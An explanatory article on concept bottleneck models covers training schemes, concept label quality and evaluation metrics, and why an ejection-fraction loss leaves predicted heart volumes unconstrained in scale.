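# Validating interpretable intermediate concepts in concept bottleneck models

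## Concept bottleneck models and the claims to be tested

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that works in two steps. It first uses an input, such as an X-ray, to predict a handful of named quantities that a specialist would recognise, such as the narrowing of a joint or the presence of a bone spur. It then computes its final output, such as a grade of arthritis, from these quantities, which are called concepts. An ordinary neural network has thousands of unnamed numbers between the image and the diagnosis. In a concept bottleneck model, a doctor can read the predicted value of each concept, replace one they disagree with, and see whether the diagnosis changes. This is useful only if each value measures the concept it is named after.

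Researchers built recognisers of faces and animals on this plan as early as 2009, but networks that go straight from pixels to answer soon beat them on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design for modern networks and supplied the notation that most later work uses. The input is $x$, the true values of the concepts are $c$ and the true output is $y$. A concept encoder $g$ maps the input to predicted concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a prediction head $f$ maps those to the predicted output, so the whole model is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The concept layer is called a bottleneck because the input can affect the output only through $\hat{c}$. A network that predicts concepts and diagnosis side by side lacks this property, so changing one of its predicted concepts does not change its diagnosis.

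### The knee X-ray task and three ways of training

Koh and colleagues' medical example is grading knee osteoarthritis. The data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. The dataset contains 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate severity from 0 to 4. Its ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone (sclerosis) and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Radiologists weigh the same features when they assign the grade, so the task suits a concept bottleneck model unusually well.

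The reference labels, the expert readings used as correct answers, needed some preparation. Apart from joint space narrowing, the study's readers recorded these features only for participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else, so a zero for "bone spur" can mean that a radiologist found none or that nobody checked. Because the concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees with these labels, the researchers merged the two grades, leaving a scale of 0 to 3. They also dropped eight features absent from at least 95% of the training data and rescaled the remaining ten to a common mean and spread. A predicted bone-spur value of 1.5 is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above the training average and has to be converted back before it can be compared with a radiologist's grade.

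Training requires a loss $L_C$ for errors in the concepts and a loss $L_Y$ for errors in the output. Koh and colleagues combined these losses, summed over the training examples, in three ways.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, both on the reference labels:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(c), y)$$

Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, then freezes it and fits the head on the encoder's predictions:

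$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(\hat{g}(x)), y)$$

Joint training fits both at once on a weighted sum:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum \left( L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c) \right)$$

Under independent training, the head learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones when the model is in use. Sequential training lets the head adapt to the encoder's typical mistakes. In joint training, errors in the final grade also alter the encoder, so the concept values can come to carry any information that lowers the grade error, even if it has nothing to do with the concepts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pulls the predicted concepts toward their reference labels. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training without concepts, and as it grows very large, the result resembles sequential training.

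The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee task. The typical error (root mean square) on the 0-to-3 scale was 0.435 for the independent model and 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. The second task was to name a bird's species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of photographs, the standard network 17.5%, and the independent and sequential models about 24% each. Koh and colleagues also found that replacing predicted concepts with true ones, which they call intervention, usually improved the output.

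### The forms a concept can take

Two models may both have a concept called "bone spur" but pass it to the head in different forms. The simplest form is a hard value, 0 or 1. A soft concept is a probability. Probabilities of 0.93 and 0.71 both count as "present" at the usual threshold of 0.5, but the head receives two different numbers and can treat them differently. Many models pass on a logit, the unbounded score that a sigmoid function would convert into a probability. Koh and colleagues did this for the bird task because connecting the head to the probabilities raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use "hard" for independently trained models with binary concepts, and "soft" and "logit" for jointly trained models that pass on probabilities and logits, respectively.

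A model can also represent a concept as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a concept embedding model, the encoder produces two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and uses them to estimate the probability $p$ that the concept is present. The head receives a mixture of the two, $p$ times the "present" vector plus $(1-p)$ times the "absent" one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) covers all these cases by adding a scoring function that turns each internal representation into a score people can read. The score is the same as the representation when the representation is a plain probability, but not when it is a vector. With a vector, a doctor reads "bone spur: 0.93" while the head computes the grade from dozens of numbers that the doctor cannot interpret.

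Finally, a concept may be a physical quantity, such as a volume in millilitres or a diameter in millimetres. A developer can sometimes replace the learned head with an existing medical formula that calculates the output from these quantities.

### Mutual information, completeness and side paths

The usual measure of whether a set of concepts carries enough information for its task is mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the average amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Suppose that half the knees in a collection are severely arthritic. Before looking at a knee, a person has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is severe, the same as for a fair coin toss. A bone-spur reading that matched severity in every knee would remove all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information would be one bit. A reading that matched in 90% of severe knees and 90% of the others would remove about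 0.53 bits, and a reading unrelated to severity would remove none. Mutual information detects any statistical dependence, however complex, but does not show what causes it. It also does not depend on units, so a volume carries the same information in millilitres, in litres or on a made-up scale.

A set of concepts is complete when the true concepts $C$ contain all the information in the input image $X$ that is relevant to the output $Y$. Formally, $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$, which means that once $C$ is known, $X$ gives almost no further information about $Y$. Completeness depends on the task and the concepts people chose for it, not on how well a model predicts those concepts.

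Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete in real data, since labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts that pathologists routinely record, such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the rest of the body, which the biopsy concepts do not include. The knee data had a small gap of the same kind, because the recorded concepts could not distinguish grade 0 from grade 1. Koh and colleagues closed that gap by changing the output, which a hospital can seldom do.

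The more common remedy is a side path, which lets the head compute $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ is an additional, unlabelled representation of the image. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) groups such designs together and traces them to the same motive, which is that the chosen concepts cap the accuracy of a model that relies on them alone. The cap can be low. With only 22 concepts for the bird task, Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained model identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 unlabelled values alongside the same 22 concepts, and an extra training term to keep it responsive to corrections, reached 73.3%.

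The side path makes it less clear how the model reaches its output. Koh and colleagues warned that this path may also carry information about a bone spur, so a doctor who corrects the bone-spur value corrects only part of what the head uses. Some newer designs try to link the two paths. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the extra variables share a joint probability distribution with the concepts, so correcting a concept can also shift the extra variables before both go to the same head.

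### Two volumes and an ejection fraction

For most of what follows the simplest example comes from the heart. The left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, is at its fullest at the end of diastole, when the heart relaxes, and at its emptiest at the end of systole, when it contracts. The ejection fraction (EF) is the share of the blood that leaves with each beat:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \frac{V_{ED} - V_{ES}}{V_{ED}} \times 100\%$$

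A ventricle that holds 120 mL at the end of diastole and 50 mL at the end of systole expels 70 mL, so its EF is 58.3%. Clinicians usually estimate the volumes from ultrasound. As *Learning from Scarce Labels* (2026) describes, they trace the inner border of the ventricle, typically in two views from the tip of the heart, and compute the volume as if the chamber were a stack of disks.

The two volumes form a complete set of concepts for EF by definition, and the formula can serve as the head. Han and Kim (2026) built this model in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*. An encoder predicts the two volumes from an ultrasound video, and the formula above computes the EF, with no side path.

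One might ask why anyone needs the volumes once the EF is right. Heart failure guidelines do sort patients by EF alone, into reduced (40% or less), mildly reduced (41 to 49%) and preserved (50% or more). But Freire and Vaz da Silva (2026), in *Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction in Heart Failure*, a review of the measure, point out that nobody can interpret an EF correctly without knowing the volumes and the pressures against which the heart works. When the walls thicken and the chamber shrinks, the EF can stay normal although the heart pumps too little blood. Endurance athletes often show the reverse, an enlarged ventricle with a low EF at rest and a perfectly normal output. Some invented figures make the point:

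| Ventricle | End-diastolic volume | End-systolic volume | Blood expelled per beat | EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 120 mL | 50 mL | 70 mL | 58.3% |
| Small chamber | 60 mL | 25 mL | 35 mL | 58.3% |
| Athlete's enlarged chamber | 160 mL | 85 mL | 75 mL | 46.9% |

The first two hearts have the same EF, but one delivers half as much blood as the other. Cardiologists also use the volumes directly. They judge whether a ventricle is dilating by its end-diastolic volume. When the aortic valve leaks severely, an end-systolic volume above 45 mL per square metre of body surface is one of the findings that may justify surgery on a patient without symptoms, if the surgical risk is low.

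### What a concept's name claims

Koh and colleagues used concept accuracy, which measures how closely predicted concepts match reference labels, to estimate how well the two align. They cautioned that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still score highly if the validation set is skewed. Alignment has several parts, however. Anyone who displays "end-diastolic volume: 120 mL" beside a diagnosis is making at least seven claims.

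- The value is right: an expert who measured the same heart would arrive at a similar figure.
- It is in the stated unit, so that 120 means 120 millilitres and not 120 points on a scale private to the model.
- It carries no other information. If the decimals also encode the patient's age or the likely diagnosis, the concept suffers from what the field calls leakage.
- The encoder derived it from the right evidence, here the borders of the ventricle, and not from a caption or a quirk of one hospital's scanner.
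- It drives the output as stated. If a cardiologist corrects 120 to 140 and leaves the other volume at 50, the EF should rise to 64.3%.
- It has the claimed relation to the disease. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that grades arthritis partly from swelling. Swelling may predict the grade very well, yet inducing it in a healthy knee would not produce arthritis. A concept can earn its place as a predictor without being a cause, but a doctor who chooses a treatment needs to know which it is.
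- Clinicians can rely on it for the purpose at hand, with other patients, other readers and other machines.

Some of these claims can hold while others fail, even in a very simple model. When Han and Kim trained their model to get only the EF right, its average error on 1,276 test recordings was 6.9 percentage points, slightly below the 7.1 of a network that predicted EF directly. Neither result is outstanding, since always guessing the same value gives an error of 9.1. The fixed formula guaranteed that the volumes determined the output as stated, but the volumes were absurdly small. The model put every patient's end-diastolic volume between 1.6 and 2.0 mL, while the reference volumes averaged 91.6 mL. This could happen because EF is a ratio, so 1.2 mL and 0.5 mL yield the same 58.3% as 120 mL and 50 mL, and nothing in the training favoured the realistic pair.

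## How concept predictions are scored

Concept predictions are scored against reference labels, which can come from a specialist, an instrument or a program. The meaning of a good score depends on the source of the labels and on which errors the chosen statistic counts.

### Where reference labels come from

Many clinical concepts are matters of judgement. Dermatologists examine moles through a dermoscope, a lit magnifying lens, and look for features such as an atypical pigment network (an irregular brown mesh) or a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish patch). Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, warn that the findings depend heavily on the observer's experience. A common measure of how far two readers agree is Cohen's kappa:

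$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reports the feature. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians*, two observers had kappas between 0.554 and 0.804 across twelve features, including the network and the veil. Agreement was lower in *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas*, which compared six dermatologists with a colleague of more than 20 years' experience. For an atypical pigment network, four of the six had kappas between 0.41 and 0.60, and the other two had lower kappas. For atypical globules, which are irregular clumps of pigment, two dermatologists had kappas between 0.61 and 0.80, three had kappas between 0.41 and 0.60, and one had a lower kappa.

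Percent agreement can be high even when kappa is modest, because readers often agree by chance on rare features. In *Dermoscopy of skin metastases in advanced cancer*, observers agreed more than 90% of the time on every feature except the colours pink, tan and white, where agreement was 83 to 87%. If two readers each report a feature in 5% of lesions, they would agree on 90.5% of lesions by chance, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47.

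Sometimes nobody recorded the value. Koh and colleagues, for example, entered zeros for unexamined knees. Values are also missing in CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays whose labels come from a program that searched radiologists' reports for 14 findings. Reports often do not mention a finding, because a radiologist writes to answer a clinical question and need not list everything that is absent. A developer who reads "not mentioned" as "absent" will therefore mislabel some patients.

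Converting graded opinions into yes-or-no labels is another source of error. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) built concept bottleneck models for breast lesions and lung nodules. They counted a nodule as spiculated, meaning that spikes radiate from its edge, if the radiologists' median score was at least 3. A nodule scored 2, 3, 3 and 4 is therefore spiculated, but one scored 2, 2, 3 and 4 is not, although only one reader's score differs, by one point. They also left out nodules with a median malignancy score of exactly 3, so their results describe the clearer cases.

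A segmentation program, which outlines an organ or tumour in the image, can replace the human reader for measuring volumes and diameters. Such a program is consistent, so it also repeats its mistakes. If it draws the edge of a round 20 mm nodule 1 mm too far in, the measured volume is 27% too small, and an encoder that reproduces the mistake gets a perfect score.

Developers can also take labels from a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. CLIP, the best known, rates how well an image matches a phrase. According to *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026), the dermatology datasets SkinCon and DermaCon-IN use expert labels, while the concept probabilities in MILK10k come from a model trained on medical literature. A high score on MILK10k therefore shows that two models agree.

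Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and checked the ten most common datasets. All ten have noisy, incomplete or subjective labels. CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, is the most popular by far. The table shows CUB and the five medical datasets in the top ten.

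| Dataset | Task | Images | Concepts | Papers | Problems with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | Noisy, subjective |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | Subjective |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | Severity of arthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | Missing; noise unknown |
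| PH2 | Melanoma | 200 | 7 | 4 | Subjective |

### How noisy labels limit a score

Even a flawless encoder cannot match flawed labels. Suppose that true end-diastolic volumes have a standard deviation (SD) of 45 mL across patients, and that random tracing errors add an SD of 21.8 mL. Since variances add up, the labels have an SD of 50 mL. The reliability of the labels is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between patients:

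$$\text{reliability} = \frac{45^2}{50^2} = 0.81$$

If an encoder predicted every true volume exactly, its correlation with these labels would be 0.9, the square root of their reliability. A model that scores 0.88 therefore has almost no room to improve. Averaging the tracings of two equally reliable readers would raise the reliability to about 0.90 and the maximum correlation to 0.95.

This calculation assumes that the errors are random. If they follow a pattern, an encoder can learn it and score above the ceiling without predicting the true concepts any better. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared random and patterned errors on artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, where the true concepts are known. They trained some encoders on true labels with 25% flipped at random, and others on labels from CLIP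 and from DINOv3, another pretrained image model.

| Training labels | Accuracy against the training labels | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 75% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% |

The encoder that scored worst against its own labels was by far the best. Random labelling errors are unrelated to the content of the image, so they largely cancel out during training. But if a labelling program makes a systematic error, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, the encoder learns to make the same error.

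### What each statistic measures

For yes-or-no concepts, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy is misleading for rare concepts, because an encoder that always answers "absent" is 98% accurate on a concept found in 2% of patients. Two common alternatives are the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and F1. F1 combines precision, the share of reported findings that are real, with recall, the share of real findings that the encoder reports. For quantities such as volumes, researchers mostly use mean absolute error and Pearson correlation. They less often report the spread of the predictions or the slope from regressing predictions on reference values, although both are easy to calculate. In the table, $c$ is the reference value, $\hat{c}$ the prediction, $r$ their correlation, and $s_c$ and $s_{\hat{c}}$ their standard deviations.

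| Statistic | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Probability that a random case with the concept scores higher than a random case without it | The size of the scores and the choice of threshold |
| F1 | $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall | Correct "absent" answers |
| Mean absolute error | Average of $\lvert \hat{c} - c \rvert$ | Whether predictions are too high or too low, and for which patients |
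| Pearson correlation | How closely the points follow a rising or falling straight line, from −1 to 1 | The unit, and any constant added to every prediction |
| Spread | $s_{\hat{c}}$ | Whether the right patients get the high values |
| Slope | $r \, s_{\hat{c}} / s_c$, the average change in prediction per unit change in reference | Scatter around the line, and any constant added to every prediction |

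Concept accuracy and mean AUC can rank models differently. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained two models on labels that describe each bird photograph individually. The standard concept bottleneck model had a concept accuracy of 80% and a mean AUC of 0.64. The other model, which was limited to small patches of the image, had a lower accuracy (75%) but a higher AUC (0.70).

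F1 also changes with how common a concept is. Suppose an encoder correctly classifies 95% of patients with a concept and 95% of those without it. If half of 1,000 patients have the concept, F1 is 0.95. If only 20 have it, the encoder finds 19 of them but also flags 49 patients who don't, and F1 drops to 0.43. The AUC is the same in both cases, so it is better than F1 for comparing encoders across hospitals, though worse for estimating how many false alarms a doctor will see.

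The errors a metric misses matter most when the concept is a physical quantity. If five patients have true volumes of 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 mL, and a model predicts one hundredth of each, the correlation is a perfect 1. But the mean absolute error is 118.8 mL, almost as large as the average true volume, and the slope of predicted against true volume is 0.01.

Many developers standardise values before comparing them, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation (SD). The result depends on which mean and SD they use. The true volumes have a mean of 120 and an SD of 42.4, while the predictions have a mean of 1.2 and an SD of 0.424.

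| True volume (mL) | Prediction | True volume, standardised | Prediction, standardised by its own mean and SD | Prediction, standardised by the reference mean and SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −2.81 |
| 90 | 0.9 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −2.81 |
| 120 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −2.80 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −2.79 |
| 180 | 1.8 | 1.41 | 1.41 | −2.79 |

When the predictions are normalised with their own mean and standard deviation (SD), they match the true values exactly. When they are normalised with the reference mean and SD, the average error is 2.8 SDs, which is too large to miss. Han and Kim's warning that an evaluation in normalised units cannot detect a lost physical scale therefore applies only to the first method.

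Their own heart model shows that correlation can miss a large difference in accuracy. When they trained it on EF alone, its end-systolic volumes had a correlation of 0.63 with the reference and a mean absolute error of 43.0 mL. When they also trained it on the reference volumes, the error fell to 16.0 mL, but the correlation rose only to 0.66. The difference is clear in the slope, which rose from about 0.002 to 0.36, as calculated from the figures they report.

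A slope of 0.36 is still far from 1. The prediction rises by only 36 mL when the true volume rises by 100 mL. Some flattening is normal, partly because the labels are noisy. Even a perfect measurement would have a slope of 0.81 against labels with a reliability of 0.81. Keeping uncertain predictions closer to the average also reduces the expected error. For a model that minimises squared error as well as the image allows, the slope equals $r^2$, which would be 0.44 here. Studies of medical measurement also report limits of agreement, the range that contains most individual errors, and repeatability, the variation between repeated measurements of one patient.

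### Concepts inferred from their company

High scores on all of these statistics would not show how the encoder arrived at its predictions. In a hypothetical set of 500 malignant and 500 benign lung nodules, 80% of the malignant nodules and 10% of the benign ones are spiculated. An encoder identifies malignancy perfectly from other signs, without using the nodule's edge, and predicts "spiculated" for every malignant case and no others. It gets 850 of the 1,000 nodules right, with an AUC of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.84. A radiologist who reads "malignant because spiculated" would take this for an explanation, although the encoder predicted spiculation only because it had already identified the nodule as malignant.

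Two tests expose it. The first is to calculate the AUC separately for malignant and benign nodules. Within each group, the encoder gives every nodule the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The second is to look at the unusual combinations, here the 50 spiculated benign nodules and the 100 non-spiculated malignant ones. The encoder gets all 150 wrong. Passing either test is not conclusive, because the encoder may be relying on something else that varies within a diagnosis, such as nodule size, and unusual combinations are often too few for a precise estimate.

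The labels for CUB encourage this kind of inference. Koh and colleagues replaced the labels of individual photographs with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a blue jay has the same concept labels, even if the bird's legs are hidden. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model can then reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its concepts in a table. They also found that the species labels match the original photograph labels for only about 82% of pairs of images and concepts. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, since one person labelled each photograph, but agreement rises only to 84% among the labels the annotators were most certain of. An encoder that detected only what is visible should therefore score around 82% against the species labels, whereas the standard model scored 95%.

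For a direct test, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, generated 38,400 realistic pictures of familiar birds with one feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An independently trained concept bottleneck model that was 95.9% accurate on ordinary photographs recognised the new feature in 40.8% of the altered pictures, while human volunteers recognised it in 94.0%. The best model tested, a concept embedding model, reached 45.7%.

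A low detection rate alone could mean that the models tend to predict "absent" for an unfamiliar kind of picture. One of them did predict "absent" almost every time. The removed feature is better evidence, because the independent model still predicted it as "present" in 48.4% of the pictures. For the blue jay with the yellow crown, the model in Bader and colleagues' example predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay.

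Medical images contain similar clues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that classified chest X-rays from CheXpert as normal or abnormal. The concepts it relied on most included one that responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These show that a doctor already suspected or knew of an illness, and an encoder could use them to predict many findings without using the parts of the image that show the heart or lungs.

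Training methods can make the problem worse. To reduce the need for expert labels, Ma and Gilhuijs gave their encoder concept labels for only some patients and trained it on the rest to match how often each concept typically occurs in benign and malignant cases. With labels for 10% of patients, this method and a related adjustment to the prediction head raised the mean concept AUC for breast masses from 0.619 to 0.741. But an encoder can match these frequencies by basing its concept predictions on whether a mass looks benign or malignant, and this could raise the reported AUCs because they pool both groups. Separate AUCs for benign and malignant cases would show how much of the improvement comes from better recognition of the features.

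### Rare concepts and averages

Most papers report a single average over all concepts. If nine concepts have an AUC of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.50, the average is still 0.905, even though the tenth may be the one that matters. For example, in experiments with drawings of robots, Skirzyński and colleagues used a language model that answered about 80% of concept questions correctly but did no better than chance on the concept that most often needed correction.

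Rare concepts are the most likely to be predicted poorly because the encoder has few examples to learn from. Small numbers of test cases also make these failures hard to measure. Ma and Gilhuijs tested their lung model on 213 nodules. If a concept occurred in 3% of them, only about six nodules would be positive cases, and moving one from the highest score to the lowest would reduce the AUC by 0.17. They acknowledge that rare concepts may remain unstable even when the mean improves. Koh and colleagues left out eight rare knee features, which makes the average more reliable but gives no information about those features. Reporting each concept's score and number of positive cases would let readers identify weak concepts.

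### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. They can label concepts cheaply, and several studies have compared their labels with human annotation. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) used three of them: CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. The table gives precision and recall against the reference labels, averaged over concepts.

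| Labelling model | Simple 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No model was best on every dataset, and all three did worst on the shapes, even though these are easy for people to label. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images differ too much from the photographs the models were trained on. They acknowledge that larger models might do better, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the newest systems. The variation between datasets is the more useful finding, because a labelling model that does well on one dataset may do badly on another.

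Models with poor concept predictions still gave accurate final answers. On the faces, where the task was to predict a celebrity's gender, every model trained on machine labels had an F1 of at least 0.95 for the final output. Their mean concept AUCs were at or below chance, ranging from 0.32 to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for a model trained on human labels. On the birds, a model trained on CLIP's ratings named species almost as well as the model trained on reference labels, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.69, but its concept AUC was 0.25 against 0.91.

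Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how this can happen. In many of these designs, the encoder multiplies the image features $h(x)$ by a matrix $W_c$ to obtain the concepts, and the head multiplies the concepts by a second matrix $W_f$. The two steps amount to one:

$$W_f \, (W_c \, h(x)) = W \, h(x), \qquad W = W_f W_c$$

With enough concepts, the model can learn the same $W$ whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, and the model still classified more than 85% of images correctly in a task with 100 categories. Developers who use machine labels because they lack expert ones often report only the final output's accuracy, but that accuracy is not evidence about the concepts in such a design.

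Specialised training has not yet made models reliable at recognising fine tumour details in cancer images. Ma and Gilhuijs tested Mammo-CLIP, trained on mammograms and their reports, and CT-CLIP, trained on chest CT scans and their reports. They gave each model phrases describing a feature as present or absent and recorded which phrase matched the image better. For details such as tumour shape and margin, the concept AUCs were around 0.50, which is chance level. Ma and Gilhuijs note that such models learn broad knowledge, often about whole organs, whereas these concepts describe fine details of a single lesion.

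## What the training objective leaves undetermined

A model reliably learns a property of a concept only if getting that property wrong raises the training loss. When Han and Kim trained their heart model on ejection fraction alone, volumes a hundred times too small did not raise the loss, and the model predicted end-diastolic volumes below 2 mL. Simple algebra shows before training which properties a given loss will not constrain.

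### The invariance proposition

Let $f$ be the prediction head, as before, and let $\tau$ be a transformation of the concept values, such as halving them all. The output is invariant under $\tau$ if $f(\tau(c)) = f(c)$ for every $c$. Suppose this holds for every transformation in a group, which is a collection where any two transformations combine into another member and each can be undone. The orbit of $c$ is the set of values that the group can turn $c$ into. By Han and Kim's proposition, a loss on the output then determines only which orbit the concept values lie in, not which values they take within it.

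The proof is short. Take a patient with true output $y$ and predicted concepts $\hat{c}$, and replace $\hat{c}$ with $\tau(\hat{c})$. Since the output stays the same, so does the loss:

$$L_Y(f(\tau(\hat{c})), y) = L_Y(f(\hat{c}), y)$$

Every member of the orbit has the same loss, so minimising the loss cannot favour one over another, even with more data or longer training. This belongs with identifiability results, which establish what data can determine about a model, and Han and Kim do not present it as new mathematics. Their contribution is to use it to decide what supervision a concept bottleneck model needs.

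For EF, the transformations multiply both volumes by the same positive number $\lambda$:

$$\frac{\lambda V_{ED} - \lambda V_{ES}}{\lambda V_{ED}} = \frac{V_{ED} - V_{ES}}{V_{ED}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, 120 and 50 mL become the 1.2 and 0.5 mL of the earlier example. Training reduces the loss in small steps, none of which leads towards the right scale. Starting from 120 and 50 mL, a 1% increase in the end-diastolic volume raises EF by about 0.42 percentage points, and a 1% increase in the end-systolic volume lowers it by the same amount, so increasing both by 1% leaves EF unchanged.

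The EF loss fixes each patient's volumes only up to a scale factor $\lambda$, which can differ between patients because the total loss is a sum over patients. Han and Kim understate the problem by describing the rescaling as common to all patients. Suppose the model predicts volumes of 1.2 and 0.5 for a patient whose true volumes are 120 and 50 mL, and 0.9 and 0.375 for a patient whose true volumes are 180 and 75 mL. Both EFs are still 58.3%, but the larger heart has the smaller predicted volumes. An EF loss therefore doesn't guarantee the unit of the volumes or their order across patients.

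### The echocardiography experiment

Han and Kim used EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection of heart ultrasound videos from Stanford University, with 7,460 recordings for training, 1,288 for validation and 1,276 for testing. From each recording they took a clip of 32 frames, using every second frame so that nearly every clip would cover a full heartbeat. Their encoder was a video transformer that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of the videos and then to predict ejection fraction (EF). Every version of the model started from this encoder and trained for 100 more passes through the data, so the versions differed only in their loss.

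The encoder divides a clip into 16 time steps, and a small network assigns a positive volume to each. The model takes the largest as the end-diastolic volume and the smallest as the end-systolic volume, so it has to find the two phases of the heartbeat itself. The largest value fell within the first five steps in 97.5% of recordings and came before the smallest in 97.7%. Han and Kim conclude that bad timing did not cause the errors in scale. The check is indirect because it uses positions in the clip rather than the frames that human readers marked as end-diastole and end-systole.

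The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{EF} + \mu L_{vol}$$

$L_{EF}$ is the absolute error in EF, and $L_{vol}$ is the absolute error in the two volumes, in millilitres. Setting $\mu$ to zero trains the model on EF alone. Han and Kim also tried weights of 3 and 10, and a version that divided the volume errors by the mean volume of each batch of patients.

| Training | EF error (points) | End-systolic error (mL) | End-diastolic error (mL) | SD of end-systolic predictions (mL) | SD of end-diastolic predictions (mL) |
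|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF only | 6.89 | 43.0 | 89.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| EF and volumes, $\mu = 3$ | 7.30 | 16.0 | 25.8 | 19.6 | 22.5 |
| EF and volumes, $\mu = 10$ | 7.70 | 16.6 | 26.5 | 17.9 | 22.5 |
| EF and volumes, divided by batch mean | 7.57 | 16.6 | 26.5 | 18.1 | 21.5 |

The reference volumes had SDs of 35.7 mL (end-systolic) and 45.7 mL (end-diastolic), but the model trained on EF alone gave almost every patient the same volumes. Its end-diastolic error was 89.8 mL, about the same as if it had always predicted zero, since the average true volume was 91.6 mL. The predicted volumes were probably so small because of where training started. The network ends in a softplus function, which keeps the volumes positive and turns an input of 0 into 0.69. An untrained network usually produces values near 0 before this step, and the EF loss didn't push the volumes up from there.

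The end-systolic predictions still had a correlation of 0.63 with the reference. Han and Kim say that the model kept part of the ordering but lost the unit, as their proposition predicts. However, the proposition does not predict that any ordering will survive, because $\lambda$ can vary between patients. The correlation more likely comes from EF. If the predicted end-diastolic volume is nearly constant, the predicted end-systolic volume is roughly proportional to $1 - \mathrm{EF}$, and hearts with a low EF tend to have a large end-systolic volume. The formula creates no such link for the end-diastolic volume, which had a correlation of −0.22. Han and Kim consider even the sign of this figure meaningless, because the predictions barely vary.

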